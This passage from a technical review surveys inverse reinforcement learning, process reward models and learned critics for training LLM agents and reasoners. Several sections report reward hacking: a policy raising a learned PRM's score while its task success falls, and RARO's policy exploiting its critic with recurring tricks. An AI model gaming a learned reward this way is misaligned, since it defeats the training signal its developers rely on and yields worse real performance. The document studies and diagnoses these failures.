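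SPIN's theory offers a sounder starting point. If each expert state is treated as a prompt, the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to each state separately, and training stops changing the agent once its action probabilities match the expert's. But a state is the entire text so far, so the data usually contain only one expert action per state, which is little evidence of how often the expert would have chosen a different one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds of training will bring the agent closer to matching the expert.

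The sneaker page shows how repeated rounds might fail to bring the agent closer to the expert. The agent starts with a 30% chance of selecting the colour, and the expert's chance is 90%. The ratio of the expert's probability to the agent's is 3 for selecting the colour and 1/7 for not selecting it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the minimising policy squares these ratios, which gives the new agent a 99.5% chance of selecting the colour and overshoots the expert. A second complete round returns it to 30%, and a third takes it back to 99.5%. By this formula, rounds of complete optimisation approach the expert only when $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. StepAgent's reflection stage uses a single epoch and a low learning rate, so each round stops far short of the minimum, which is probably a bigger reason for its stability than anything in the proof.

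### When the agent's action is as good as the expert's

If the agent writes exactly what the expert wrote, the two terms in the preference loss cancel and the weights do not change. But the agent might write a different, equally good action, such as selecting the size before the colour when the expert did the reverse, or putting the same search words in another order. StepAgent-Implicit still treats that action as the rejected one and lowers its probability relative to the expert's. The agents also write some brief reasoning before each action. If the loss covers that text too, it can penalize the agent's wording even when the agent clicks the same button as the expert.

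In principle, varied demonstrations would even this out, because each of two equally good actions would be preferred about as often as rejected. With one demonstration per state, the balance depends on how well the model generalises from similar states. The discriminator has the same difficulty, because it estimates whether an action is typical of the expert, and an untypical action may be just as useful or better.

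The problem grows as the agent improves, because a larger share of its actions that differ from the expert's will be acceptable. Deng and colleagues' results fit this. They repeated inspection and reflection up to nine times, and on WebShop, Implicit peaked after three iterations and Inverse after seven, before both declined. They attribute the decline to a stronger agent no longer producing clearly worse actions to contrast with the expert's. Sampling more actions for each state helped only up to three samples. Their data table lists no validation set for WebShop, so if they chose the number of iterations by score, they would have had to use the test tasks, which would inflate the result.

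Song and colleagues also found this kind of training fragile when they tried a step-level version of ETO. The agent took over from the expert at each step, and the two actions were ranked by the final reward. With ETO's usual settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a larger $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, still below 63.1 for plain fine-tuning and 67.4 for ETO on whole trajectories. They suspect that a single final reward is too noisy a measure of one action. StepAgent avoids that noise by assuming that the expert's action is always better, and its learning rate lies between the two they tried.

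Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested a method even closer to StepAgent-Implicit. At expert states, they used DPO to train the agent to prefer the expert's action over its own alternatives. With Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 47.3% after imitation to 53.1% on WebShop, and from 80.5% to 82.8% on ALFWorld. So a separate group also found that step comparisons can improve on imitation. But training collapsed within tens of steps on both tasks, and these scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

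Zhang and colleagues did better by executing the agent's alternative actions and training on the results. One of their methods first trains the model to predict the page or message that follows its action. It reached 58.6% on WebShop and 85.9% on ALFWorld. The other has the model compare the outcomes of the expert's action and the alternative, and explain why the expert's was preferable. It then trains the model to produce the explanation and the expert's action together. This method reached 58.2% on WebShop and 85.2% on ALFWorld. Neither method uses a reward, but both need an environment where the agent can try actions.

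The most direct remedy is to check whether the agent's action was worse than the expert's. Xiong and colleagues do this in iterative step-level process refinement (IPR). They published it five months before StepAgent, but Deng and colleagues do not include it in their comparison. As in StepAgent, the agent acts from points along the expert's trajectory. A fixed copy of the fine-tuned agent then finishes the task five times from the expert's action and five times from the agent's, and each action's score is the average final reward. IPR keeps the pair only if the agent's action scores lower by more than a set margin and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward than the expert's. This usually removes pairs in which the agent's action is as good as the expert's. On WebShop, these scores ranked up to 82% of the pairs in the same order as a hand-written scoring rule for individual pages.

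With Llama-3-8B, IPR scored 72.0 on WebShop, against 66.2 for ETO in the same experiments. StepAgent's best score with a model of the same name was 67.6, though the two groups used different numbers of demonstrations. IPR also trains on whole trajectories and on the supervised loss, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the filter. Removing only the step-level comparisons lowered the score with Llama-2-7B from 71.3 to 66.4, which suggests that they contribute substantially. Even with filtering, IPR's WebShop score eventually declined, peaking at the fourth iteration and falling to 68.1 at the fifth. The extra attempts made training take about three times as long as ETO's, and they require a final reward and an environment that can continue from any step, neither of which StepAgent needs during reflection.

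## InversePRM: learning step scores from demonstrations and the agent's own attempts

IPR needs several extra attempts at the task to score each action. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trains a second language model to predict such scores, so that it can rate a new action without playing out the task. A model that scores individual steps of a trajectory is called a process reward model (PRM). Choudhury trains it in two ways. AgentPRM uses the environment's final rewards, while InversePRM uses an expert's demonstrations instead. Unlike StepAgent, which samples the agent's actions only at expert states, InversePRM also has the agent make complete attempts of its own.

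### AgentPRM: step values from final rewards

In each round of AgentPRM, the current policy attempts the training tasks several times. For every state $s$ and action $a$ that occurred, Choudhury gathers the trajectories that passed through the pair and averages the reward that followed:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{\text{trajectories through } (s,a)} \big(r_t + \gamma\,r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,r_{t+2} + \cdots\big)$$

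Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of these trajectories and $t$ is the step at which each one reached the pair. The average estimates the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$.

Suppose five shopping attempts reach the page of the right sneaker by the same route. Two of them buy at once without selecting a colour and earn 0.75 each. The other three select black and blue. Two of these then buy and earn 1 each, but the third goes back, opens a different shoe and ends with 0.5. Without discounting, the value is 0.75 for buying at once and 0.83 for selecting the colour. The third attempt lowers the value of selecting the colour even though its mistake came later, because $Q^\pi$ measures what this policy tends to achieve afterwards.

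The PRM then learns to predict these averages from the text of the state and the action. Several attempts can only be averaged if they reach exactly the same state, which is rare because a state is the whole record so far. For most steps the target is therefore the result of one attempt, which assigns credit no better than GRPO does. The PRM improves on this by generalising across similar situations. Choudhury also tried training a PRM only on pairs of actions from the same state, with a Bradley–Terry loss. It worked about as well, although far fewer states had such pairs.

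Finally, the policy changes to earn higher scores from the PRM:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big)$$

This is the objective that led to DPO, with the PRM's score as the reward and the previous round's policy as the reference. Choudhury optimises it with online DPO. The policy generates two actions for the same state, the PRM ranks them, and a DPO update favours the higher-scoring one. Using $\pi_{i-1}$ as the reference keeps the new policy close to the behaviour the PRM was trained on. The next round trains a new PRM on new attempts.

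### InversePRM: getting a reward out of a value

With demonstrations and no final rewards, there is nothing to average. Choudhury instead treats IRL as a game between a reward function and a policy:

$$\min_\pi \max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. The reward moves to put the expert as far ahead of the agent as possible, and the policy moves to close the gap. Played directly, this game would require a full run of AgentPRM for every new reward, which is the nested loop that made older IRL algorithms so expensive.

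A familiar identity removes the inner loop. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so the reward is the difference between the two values:

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the action and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. Choudhury therefore trains a single model of $Q$, without a separate model of $r$. Earlier work on imitation learning used the same substitution.

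In each round, the current policy first attempts tasks. Its transitions (a state, an action and the next state) join a pool with those of all earlier policies. For every transition in the pool or the demonstrations, the current policy then proposes a next action $a'$. The environment never executes $a'$, which is used so that $Q$ describes the current policy, even at states that the expert or an older policy reached.

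The PRM trains as a classifier on the difference

$$d = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

so that $\sigma(d)$ is high for the expert's transitions and low for those in the pool. The policy update is the same as AgentPRM's and uses states from the agent's own attempts.

Keeping old attempts in the pool matters because a classifier trained only against the latest policy could stop penalizing a mistake once the agent stopped making it. The agent could then start making it again.

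### One transition with numbers, and a sign error

The loss for this classifier should be

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\sigma(d)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(d))\big]$$

Choudhury puts a plus sign before the second term in both the text and the algorithm, but an example shows why that can't be right.

On the page of the right sneaker from the earlier example, the expert selects the colour black and blue, and in the resulting state the current policy proposes "buy now". If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the PRM gives these two actions values of 0.8 and 0.5, then $d = 0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, $\sigma(d)$ is about 0.59 and the loss is about 0.53. The update raises the value of selecting the colour with weight 0.41 and lowers the value of buying afterwards with weight 0.37.

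Buying is now the correct action, and the expert's next transition, which is the same purchase, almost cancels the reduction in its value. That transition ends the attempt, so there is no later value to subtract, $d$ is 0.5, and the update raises the value of buying with a weight of 0.38. If the policy had proposed going back to the search results instead, the update would have lowered the value of that action, and no demonstration would have offset the reduction. At expert states, InversePRM therefore in effect compares the expert's action with the agent's, much as StepAgent does.

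In one attempt from the pool, the agent bought the sneaker without selecting a colour. Suppose the PRM values that purchase at 1.0, above the expert's action. This transition also ends the attempt, so $d = 1.0$ and $\sigma(d)$ is about 0.73. The correct loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the update lowers the value with a weight of 0.73. If we treat the values as independent parameters and take a step of size 0.5, buying immediately drops from 1.0 to about 0.63 and selecting the colour rises from 0.8 to about 1.01, so the PRM now ranks the two actions correctly.

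With the printed sign, the same term would be −1.31, and raising the value of the bad purchase from 1 to 2 would lower it to −2.13. Training would push $d$ up without limit for both the expert and the agent, and the classifier would label everything as expert behaviour. The printed sign is almost certainly a mistake, because Choudhury describes the step as ordinary binary classification and the game above subtracts the agent's reward.

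With an ideal classifier, $d$ would equal the log-ratio of the expert's density to the pool's, for the same reason as in GAIL. $Q$ is the discounted sum of these log-ratios over the rest of the attempt. An action therefore scores well if it leads the current policy into situations typical of the expert, as in GAIL but not in StepAgent.

### Results on household tasks

Choudhury tested both methods on ALFWorld, using 134 tasks that differ from the training tasks and allowing up to 30 actions for each. The policy and the PRM were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models. The expert was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, previously trained with feedback from GPT-4o, and it succeeded on 91.0% of the tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 of its demonstrations produced a policy that succeeded on only 63.4%. The two PRM methods shared a starting policy and then improved as follows:

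| Success rate (%) | AgentPRM | InversePRM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | not run |

Demonstrations made learning faster. InversePRM solved 12 more tasks than AgentPRM after one round, but its lead was only about one task after two rounds, and AgentPRM finished slightly higher after its third. That final difference is two tasks, or possibly one, which is too small to mean much. The count is uncertain because InversePRM's results by task type add up to 117 successes, while its overall success rate of 86.6% on 134 tasks corresponds to 116.

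Most of the remaining gap between InversePRM and the expert comes from tasks that require moving two objects. The expert solved 16 of these 17 tasks, while InversePRM solved 6 both before and after the first round, and 11 after the second. AgentPRM had already solved 10 after its first round.

The PRM was more useful for training than for choosing actions. When Choudhury used the first InversePRM model to pick the best of several actions from the starting policy, success rose only to 69.0%, compared with 82.8% from training against the same model. This is probably because the starting policy seldom proposes the better action. Choosing among actions helped more once the policy had improved. AgentPRM's final policy reached 91.0%, the same as the expert, when its PRM chose among 16 actions at each step.

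It is unclear how much data InversePRM saved, because Choudhury gives two figures for AgentPRM. Choudhury reports 10,000 attempts per round when describing AgentPRM, but attributes the same AgentPRM scores to 70,000 attempts when comparing it with InversePRM. The larger figure seems more likely, because a first-round run explicitly limited to 10,000 attempts was very unstable. If so, InversePRM needed far fewer attempts, since its whole pool held 10,000. If the smaller figure is correct, the two methods made similar numbers of attempts in the first round, and InversePRM also used 10,000 expert demonstrations.

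It is also unclear what the demonstrations contributed. Choudhury attributes AgentPRM's slow start to having to discover good actions by trial and error, and tested this by changing only how the first round explored. In one run, half of the states used to update the policy came from the expert's trajectories, while the PRM and the starting policy stayed the same. Success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%. Another run used no demonstrations but added a few lines to the prompt telling the agent to form a strategy and explore alternatives, and success peaked at 84%.

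Both results are close to InversePRM's 82.8%. The first-round lead is therefore weak evidence that a reward inferred from an expert is better than one learned from final scores, because better exploration can produce a gain of the same size. InversePRM's main advantage is that it can learn without final scores, which both modified AgentPRM runs still needed.

### Why practice helps an agent recover

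InversePRM's lead over supervised fine-tuning, 86.6% to 63.4%, is harder to dismiss because both used the same expert demonstrations. Choudhury attributes the gap to errors that compound in cloning, which InversePRM reduces by having the agent practise in the environment and learn to correct its mistakes.

Suppose the shopping agent has opened the page for a sneaker that isn't waterproof, and no demonstration covers that page. InversePRM still updates the policy there because the agent's own attempts reach that page. Buying the wrong shoe appears only in the pool, so the PRM learns to give it a low score. Going back leads to a results page like those in the demonstrations, from which the current policy may well find the right shoe. $Q$ includes the value of those later steps. But the agent's record still contains the wrong turn, so its state after going back never exactly matches one of the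 expert's, and the PRM has to generalise from records without the mistake.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents drift from an expert when fixing software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns. They converted the record at each turn into a vector and compared the distribution of the agents' vectors with that of the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Although the agents had already been fine-tuned on the expert's demonstrations, the distance rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and kept growing after that.

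To fix this, they let the agent start and have the expert take over at a random turn. In one example, the agent spends 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert takes over and fixes it. They train only on the expert's part of the trajectory, and only if the final code passes the tests. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained on 961 such trajectories and 961 ordinary demonstrations solved 23 more of 500 test problems than one trained on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations.

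When Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter agent only on its own successful attempts, its performance fell severely, and a 7-billion-parameter agent improved little if at all. An agent apparently needs both to visit the states that its own mistakes lead to and to get some guidance on what to do there. In Lauffer and colleagues' method, a live expert provides that guidance. InversePRM uses recorded demonstrations instead, but it relies on the PRM to score steps in situations that the expert never faced.

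### When the learned score rises and success falls

A policy trained against a PRM will find the actions that the PRM overrates. This is a form of reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Choudhury observed it in an AgentPRM run whose PRM had learned from 10,000 attempts. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the reward the PRM assigned on validation data kept rising.

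Choudhury points to two causes: a policy that has moved too far from the behaviour the PRM was trained on, and a PRM trained on too few attempts. The KL penalty and the new PRM in each round address the first. In the main experiments, success levelled off within each round, and a new PRM let it rise again.

Choudhury also trained an ensemble of PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement about the policy's new actions would reveal the problem without measuring success. This worked less well because all the PRMs' scores rose together. They may have shared the same blind spots, since they all learned from attempts by the same policy.

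Reward shaping worked better. Choudhury mixed the PRM's usual target with advice from an existing policy $\mu$ that succeeded on about 65% of tasks:

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

The advantage $A^\mu(s,a)$ measures how much taking action $a$ in state $s$ improves the expected return of $\mu$. With only 10,000 attempts and no shaping, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. With shaping at $\alpha = 0.5$, it rose steadily to 82%, well above the success rate of $\mu$. But Choudhury estimated the advantages from 70,000 trajectories of $\mu$, so this doesn't really help someone who has only 10,000.

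Learned scores can fail even when they only select actions and do not train the policy. *AgentPRM* by Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) describes a different method from Choudhury's AgentPRM. In its WebShop tests, a model that predicts final rewards guided a 0.5-billion-parameter agent's search over possible actions. The success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened from keeping two candidates and expanding each two ways to keeping eight and expanding each eight ways. Xi and colleagues suggest reward hacking or false positives as the cause. A wider search has more chances to find an action that the model wrongly rates highly.

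Their own PRM improved from 30.5% to 62.5% over the same range. Unlike Choudhury's, it estimates values from its own predictions for neighbouring steps as well as the final reward. It also trains directly on the change in value from one step to the next, as a measure of progress. So a learned step score doesn't have to deteriorate under heavier use, although this evidence comes from a PRM that had access to final rewards.

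InversePRM has no such access, which makes reward hacking harder to notice. Choudhury describes detecting it without measuring success as an open problem. However, the InversePRM algorithm ends by choosing the best policy on a validation set, which presumably requires measuring success. InversePRM has one defence that AgentPRM lacks. If the policy discovers a bad action with a high score, that action enters the pool as a negative example in the next round, though nothing corrects the score within a round. *RSPO* (2026) raises a broader concern about agent training, listing StepAgent among several methods whose step rewards speed up learning but may conflict with the final reward.

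### Beyond ALFWorld

Choudhury tested InversePRM on one text game, in which the trained agents needed about 13 actions per task. The software tasks Lauffer and colleagues used are several times longer, and each attempt costs more. Xi and colleagues tested on WebShop and two other simulated environments but did not include InversePRM in their comparison. *rePIRL* (2026) also uses IRL to learn a PRM from expert trajectories, but its PRM scores the tokens of a model's reasoning instead of an agent's actions.

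One obstacle to wider use of InversePRM is that it needs demonstrations with written reasoning, because Choudhury's set-up treats the reasoning an agent writes before its command as part of the action. An expert language model can easily supply this reasoning, but a recording of a person shopping online contains only clicks and typed text. A classifier trained on such recordings could separate the person from the agent just by checking for written reasoning. Even when the expert is a language model, the classifier might rely on differences in writing style, which are a poor guide to whether an action was good.

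*On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* uses demonstrations that contain only actions. The model writes possible thoughts before each recorded action and earns a higher reward for thoughts that make that action more probable. This provides a reward for every step without annotated reasoning. On text games and tool-calling tasks, the method matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations with full reasoning, and it did much better than cloning the actions alone. It also avoids the problem of writing style, since the reward depends on how well a thought predicts the expert's action, not on the expert's wording.

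## Trained critics in place of answer checkers

For some tasks, such as writing poetry, there are plenty of good examples but no program that can grade a new attempt. A model can copy the examples, but they seldom include the reasoning behind them, so copying does little to teach it to reason. Since October 2025, several groups have applied IRL to this problem. They train a critic, a model that learns from expert answers what a good answer looks like, and reward the policy for answers that the critic favours. Most of their tests are in mathematics, where they can compare the critic with an answer checker.

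### RARO: judging answers in pairs

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, call their method Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). For each question $q$ they have an expert's answer $a$, without its reasoning. The policy writes some reasoning $z$ and then an answer. To imitate the expert directly, training would have to raise

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(a,z\mid q)$$

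which is a sum over every line of reasoning that could end in $a$, and there are far too many to add up.

RARO instead learns a reward $r_\phi(a,q)$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. A policy that fully optimises this reward under a KL penalty is the tilted policy from the DPO derivation, so the log-probability of an answer is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q) + r_\phi(a,q)/\beta - \log Z(q)$. Differentiating with respect to $\phi$ gives the change that makes the expert's answers more likely:

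$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big)$$

Training raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's, much as in GAIL. The reward depends only on the answer, so the sum over reasoning disappears.

This derivation covers a critic that receives one answer and labels it as the expert's or the policy's. Cai and colleagues found that such a critic trains badly. As the policy improves, the critic has nothing to compare an answer with and ends up guessing, which turns the policy's reward into noise. RARO therefore gives the critic both answers to the same question. The critic is itself a language model, and it reasons in writing before it picks one answer or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the rewards are:

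| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, the critic maximizes its expected reward by picking an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. If the two answers are identical, guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average, so it should declare a tie. The policy then gets 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

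The table also creates a bad incentive. When a question has one right answer and the expert gives it, the policy can earn the full reward of 1 only if the critic prefers a wrong answer to the right one or guesses between two equal answers.

### Keeping the two roles in balance

Cai and colleagues saw the policy exploit the critic in this way, cycling through a fixed set of tricks. To fix this, they drew half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all the policy's past answers, similar to InversePRM's pool of old attempts. Without this store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie.

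The critic also constantly declared ties when it had to judge without reasoning first. The other main measure is to use one model for both roles, with a different prompt for each. This saves memory and lets a single update train both roles on a mixed batch.

On DeepMath, a set of varied mathematical problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with the full method. Removing the store of old answers lowered this to 35.4%, removing the critic's reasoning to 35.9%, and judging answers one at a time to 36.9%. Removing the tie option gave 38.6%, and using separate models gave 39.4%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the last two differences are only weak evidence that those changes hurt performance.

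### How close the critic comes to a real checker

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, as in 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). In DeepMath, it solves math problems from a set of about 103,000 with known answers. In the third task, it writes a poem from a short prompt. The expert answers for the poetry task are about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, for which GPT-5 wrote matching prompts. The score is the share of test prompts on which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

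| Task and model size | Untrained (%) | Best alternative without a checker (%) | RARO (%) | Real checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none |

RARO improved the untrained model's score about 94% as much as training with a real answer checker did on Countdown, but only 55–60% as much on DeepMath. This is probably because checking a Countdown answer takes one line of arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer can mean solving the problem. On Countdown, RARO also needed more training iterations than training with a real checker did. Each iteration took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

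Two of the alternatives use implicit signals. One uses three rounds of DPO to train the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own, as SPIN does. At every model size, it scored lower on DeepMath than the fine-tuned model it started from. The other rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable, as the previous section described for agents' actions. It was the best alternative on DeepMath but reached only 2.2% on Countdown.

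Part of RARO's lead over supervised fine-tuning comes from reasoning before answering. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7% on Countdown regardless of its token limit, which suggests that it answered straight away. RARO's score rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096.

### Correctness or the expert's style

A critic could learn to recognise the expert by style alone, but RARO's critic sees few stylistic cues on mathematical tasks because it receives only final answers, such as "y = x". It is prompted to pick the correct answer, and in the published examples it solves the problem again before deciding.

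A stronger test is to have the critic choose between two of the policy's own answers, since the expert wrote neither. Cai and colleagues did this in knockout tournaments. On DeepMath, choosing among 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 58% to 68.4%, so its critic could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree. It was far from perfect, however. In normal training, about 70% of the critic's verdicts were ties. If that figure comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepMath runs, where the policy solved only about 41% of the test problems, many of those ties probably involved wrong answers.

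In poetry, the tournament left the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate at 25.0%. The rewards oscillated during training, and critics from different stages could prefer very different poems. Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from the critic's explanations. In one published example, the critic describes a poem as directly related to the sinking of the Titanic, later describes it as not explicitly using tragedy, and then picks it. The tie reward for poetry is 0.5, so guessing a winner earns at least as much on average as declaring a tie, which may make the verdicts noisier.

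The policy did learn to write poems that GPT-5 picks more often, with a win rate about four times that of the fine-tuned model. But no humans judged the poems, and the higher win rate could reflect either better poems or closer imitation of published ones.

### R-AIRL: sorting attempts by their final answers

Style is a bigger danger when the critic also reads the reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from demonstrations that include full reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier that gives each token a probability $D$ of belonging to good reasoning, and the token's reward is the log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$.

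R-AIRL uses both expert and policy traces as positive and negative examples, to stop the classifier from simply recognising the expert's phrasing. The positives include the expert traces and policy traces whose final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are policy traces with a different answer and expert traces with added errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.

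Fanconi and colleagues measured how much this matters with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Without answer matching, the policy reached 31% accuracy, and the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18. Answer matching raised these to 56% and 0.47. Adding the corrupted expert traces left accuracy about the same, but raised the reward's correlation with correctness to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. This is the clearest evidence in these papers that a plain expert-or-policy classifier mostly learns something other than correctness when it reads whole traces.

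R-AIRL uses outcome labels, although Fanconi and colleagues call it "verifier-free" because no outside program grades the answers. When a question has one right answer and the expert gives it, comparing final answers with the expert's does the same thing as an answer checker. One could give the resulting labels directly to the policy as its reward. In Fanconi and colleagues' experiments, training with an ordinary outcome reward beat the best version of R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.2 to 5.2 points.

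R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine comparisons, counting only the best of three reward densities in each. Scoring only the last token usually worked best. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% with last-token scoring, 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning, and 38.4% with every token scored. Even when R-AIRL scores every token, it does not assign credit to individual steps during training, because it averages the token rewards and gives every token in the trace the same advantage.

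The learned reward is more useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 attempts improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. It can also help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the sharpest fall was within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the classifier had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so this result may overstate how well it finds mistakes that a model makes on its own.

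### rePIRL: why recover a reward at all

*rePIRL* gives two reasons to learn a reward before training a policy. Both rely on combining the learned reward with other rewards, which a policy that only copies the expert does not allow. If the expert's reasoning is correct but long-winded, one can add a penalty for length. If the expert handles some type of question badly, one can add a reward designed for those questions while the learned reward preserves performance on the rest.

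The method builds on maximum entropy IRL. Training raises the reward of expert trajectories and lowers that of trajectories typical of the best policy for the current reward. Since nobody has that policy, rePIRL uses attempts by the policy in training and weights each attempt $\tau$ by

$$w(\tau)=\frac{e^{r_\phi(\tau)}}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}$$

An attempt gets more weight if its reward is high relative to how likely the policy is to produce it. If two attempts have the same reward but one is half as likely, that one gets twice the weight, which corrects for how rarely it is sampled.

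The algorithm in *rePIRL* also relies on outcome labels, although the paper presents the method as needing few assumptions. It adds the policy's correct attempts to the expert data and uses only failed attempts as negatives. In the main experiments, the policy also receives the outcome reward, and the learned reward is added at a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1.

The expert trajectories come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 33.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.7% when trained with the same RL algorithm on outcome rewards alone. About three quarters of this gain comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem exam on which the model solved three problems instead of one. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 38.4% to 41.6%. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem instead of one, which gives a steadier estimate, the gains were only 0.7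 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger.

Removing the correct attempts from the expert data lowered the smaller model's average to 31.7%, the same as with outcome rewards alone. That drop also comes largely from two AIME problems, but it is consistent with R-AIRL's finding that sorting by correctness matters.

In one test, the researchers froze the learned reward and used it, without outcome rewards, to train a fresh 4-billion-parameter policy on another set of problems. The new policy did about as well as one trained with a checker, which is better evidence that the method had recovered a reward. A GAIL-style discriminator might not transfer to a new policy in this way. But outcome labels had shaped the frozen reward, so the test does not show that demonstrations alone would have been enough.

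### When the experts make mistakes

All three methods assume the expert's answer is correct. This was safe in RARO's mathematical tests, because Cai and colleagues dropped the Countdown problems that GPT-5 could not solve and took the DeepMath answers from the dataset's answer key. The assumption would often be false for real forum replies. RARO would then reward its critic for picking a wrong expert answer over a right one, and R-AIRL would label a correct solution as a negative example.

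Some earlier methods handle imperfect experts by estimating each one's skill, and others learn from demonstrations ranked by quality. A ranking is little help if two people are equally good overall but at different things. Even with skill estimates, a reward fitted to explain the data tends to favour whatever people did most often.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, look for all the rewards consistent with what is known about each demonstrator. Let $d_k$ be the occupancy measure of demonstrator $k$, and let $r\cdot d$ be the average reward of an agent with occupancy measure $d$. Someone must state a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward is feasible if

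$$\max_d\, r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k$$

Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the feasible set.

Suppose ten shoppers are on the sneaker page. One careful shopper selects the colour 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05. The other nine always buy at once and have a bound of 1, which rules out nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Together they buy at once 90.5% of the time, so a reward fitted to the pooled data favours buying at once. Giving the careful shopper more weight helps, but Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can still dominate. If a reward favours buying at once by $g$, the careful shopper falls $0.95g$ short of the best behaviour. The feasibility rule limits this shortfall to 0.05, so $g$ can be at most about 0.053, however many careless shoppers there are.

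Many rewards still pass, including one that values both actions equally. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the average demonstrator outscores a known poor baseline by the most. If the baseline always buys at once, this rule gives a reward of 1 for selecting the colour and 0 for buying. But the baseline must be worse than the demonstrators. A shopper who flips a coin selects the colour more often than these ten demonstrators do on average, so with that baseline the rule would slightly favour buying at once.

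Kim and colleagues also prove that the right rewards can be recovered without any near-optimal demonstrator, as long as each seriously wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's bound. They illustrate this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knows only one. With one demonstrator, the truly best behaviour scored 0.389 lower under the learned reward than the behaviour that maximises that reward. With all 20 demonstrators, the gap fell to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it stayed near 0.55.

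The language-model experiment uses arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "power". Each of five simulated demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to score solutions and is tested on whether it scores a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than chance.

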